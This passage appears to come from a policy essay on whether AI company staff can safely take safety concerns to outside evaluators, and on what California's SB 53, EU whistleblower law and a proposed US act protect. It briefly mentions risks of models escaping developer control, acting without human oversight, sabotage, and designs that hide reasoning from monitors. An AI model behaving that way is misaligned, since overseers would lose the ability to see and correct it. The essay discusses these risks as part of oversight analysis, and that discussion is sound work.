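Under Apollo's terms, Ines couldn't be sure of a private conversation. Boise State Public Radio reports that if she contacts Apollo and OpenAI hasn't already approved her, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI would then know that she had gone to an outsider, possibly before she had explained why.

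Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before it can publish even what an approved employee says. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These rules give some protection against a cover-up and also protect the company from false rumours. But independent evidence is much easier to find for a fact about a model than for a conversation in which a manager told Ines to drop her request.

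The day before Anthropic announced its agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's encouragement to share information may have a similar effect, but an employee could still worry about what her manager would hear. A written rule that staff may take any safety concern to METR without permission would address that worry more directly.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn in a dispute partly about contact with an outside researcher, so a cautious employee may not want to be the first to test the new terms.

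### Who chooses the evaluator?

Both companies choose their own evaluators and can turn one down. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before.

Evaluators that want companies to invite them back have a reason to avoid offending them. In its *Frontier Risk Report* on February and March 2026, which covered several companies, METR said it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety, though it stood by its conclusions. According to a reader who commented on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could have withdrawn at any time without anyone outside knowing.

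METR (2026) disclosed in a note on its June evaluation of GPT‑5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million over six months, so METR isn't obviously short of money, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the company gives it access.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend standard contract terms to stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and want ways found to pay them without making them depend on the company under review. Several authors work for organisations that would gain business from more auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. Their proposals would still make it harder for companies to drop evaluators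 who listen to unhappy staff.

The US government has so far left outside evaluation up to the companies. In December 2026, companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditor is to monitor the safety of their models, which does not necessarily include asking staff whether their objections were ignored.

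### What whistleblower laws cover

A law can protect staff regardless of which evaluator the company prefers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, named whistleblower protections as an important way to learn more about AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) followed later that year and took effect in January 2026.

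SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ines qualifies, but Tomas and most capabilities researchers probably don't. The definition leaves out people who may see a danger early. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September, had worked on pretraining.

An employee whom the act covers must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. Either the company has broken the act, or its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of the following:

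- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The employee can report her concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company can't punish her for reporting or use a contract to stop her. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who reported a monthly update and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Ines's manager couldn't quietly drop a report made this way, but the directors might first see it weeks after Thursday's launch.

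SB 53 also helps employees who sue after losing their jobs. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This would matter if a company found that a critic had broken a rule but punished her more harshly than it would have punished anyone else. The provision only helps if her report met the act's conditions.

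European law covers more people but fewer kinds of concern. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for their belief. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of the most powerful models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

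Each EU country puts the directive into its own law. A researcher in San Francisco could probably write to the AI Office, but she would have trouble using European employment law against her American employer. A colleague in Dublin would be in a better position.

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI staff. Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill would protect staff who report illegal conduct or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, even if the company had broken no law. It would also cover contractors and former employees.

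### Ines objects to a lawful release

Suppose Ines accepts that Thursday's launch is legal and follows the company's own rules, but thinks six failures in 200 attempts are too many for a model that could help people write malicious software. SB 53 probably doesn't protect her even if she only tells her manager. A criminal who uses the model's code is directing the attack, so the model isn't acting without human oversight. She would also need reason to expect at least $1 billion in damage from a single incident, unless many people could be hurt.

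Suppose her tests suggest the model could plan and carry out an attack of that size by itself. The release may still be lawful, but SB 53 now protects what she says to some people.

| Whom she tells | California's SB 53 | EU law, for a colleague in Dublin | The proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach, and most safely through the company's reporting channel | Would be protected |
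| A regulator | Protected if she tells the attorney general or a federal authority | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach | Would be protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Usually not protected | Would not be protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach, and in limited circumstances | Would not be protected |

The directive doesn't protect the colleague in Dublin if she believes the release is lawful. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including large-scale harm to public health or safety. If she thinks the safeguards are too weak, she may reasonably suspect a breach of that duty even though the company's lawyers disagree. She has a better chance of protection than she would if the duty had a precise limit, but she can't be sure she is protected when she speaks.

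She could go to a journalist if she had already reported the breach to the authorities and they had not acted within the deadline, normally three months. She wouldn't have to wait if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation. For a launch on Thursday, she would need one of these exceptions.

None of the three laws would normally protect Ines if she reported a concern to an evaluator working in the same building, because METR isn't a regulator and has no authority over her. European law partly solves this by letting companies appoint an outside body to run their internal reporting channel, and a report to that body counts as internal. An American company could make a similar promise in its contracts, but an employee would then have to rely on the contract.

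### When nobody has broken a rule

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, because a court can check a company's conduct against a rule. Ines and Tomas disagree about how much risk is acceptable. No law sets an acceptable failure rate for malicious software, so Tomas can release a model that Ines thinks is far too dangerous without breaking any rule she could point to.

SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company skipped a test that its framework required, Ines could report a breach. She would have a harder time if the framework let executives accept the remaining risk, as OpenAI's does, because an executive who did so would be following the framework. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

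The act protects reports of danger even when no law has been broken, but it puts much of the burden of proof on the person who objects. OpenAI staff who complained in 2024 that a week was too short to test GPT‑4o had found no specific danger. Even if they were right about the tests, a law like SB 53 might not have protected them.

There is a reasonable argument for such limits. If the law protected every disagreement about risk, a company might struggle to dismiss any researcher who had once opposed a launch, and a judge might have to decide whether a 1% failure rate was acceptable. But a law can protect a report without requiring a judge to decide whether it is correct. It could protect someone who tells a regulator in good faith that the tests were too short, while still letting the executive go ahead with the launch.

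### The case for keeping secrets

Companies have good reasons to limit what staff tell evaluators. A rival could save months of work by learning how a model is built, and a person can remember the main idea without copying a file. The Straits Times reports that companies worry about evaluators taking such information to competitors. Publishing a flaw in a monitoring system before the company fixes it could help an attacker. If outsiders could read every internal message, employees might put fewer doubts in writing.

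Someone could also steal a developer's secrets from an outside evaluator. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and searched METR's public systems for weaknesses in the other. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information either time.

Companies can reduce these risks without shutting evaluators out. In the summer pilot, OpenAI escorted the researchers and gave them devices that never left its premises. METR (2026) says it allows only approved software on its computers and lets researchers read the transcripts only of models they are authorised to study. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and people hired to break into their computer systems. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see especially sensitive material, on site and under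 a strict confidentiality agreement.

These precautions address worries about theft better than disputes over what an evaluator may publish. A company could let METR see everything and still remove an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret. Anthropic lets METR say publicly when it disagrees with a redaction, which makes that harder while keeping the secret private. METR also saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions against four criteria in its review (METR, 2026).

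Model architecture is the hardest case, because it is both a valuable secret and a safety problem. Anthropic keeps it from METR because it thinks the risk of a leak is high. Suppose an Anthropic researcher thinks a planned design would let models do far more reasoning without writing it down. She can tell METR that monitoring may get worse, but she can't explain which part of the design worries her. METR can test for the effect only after the company has paid to train the model.
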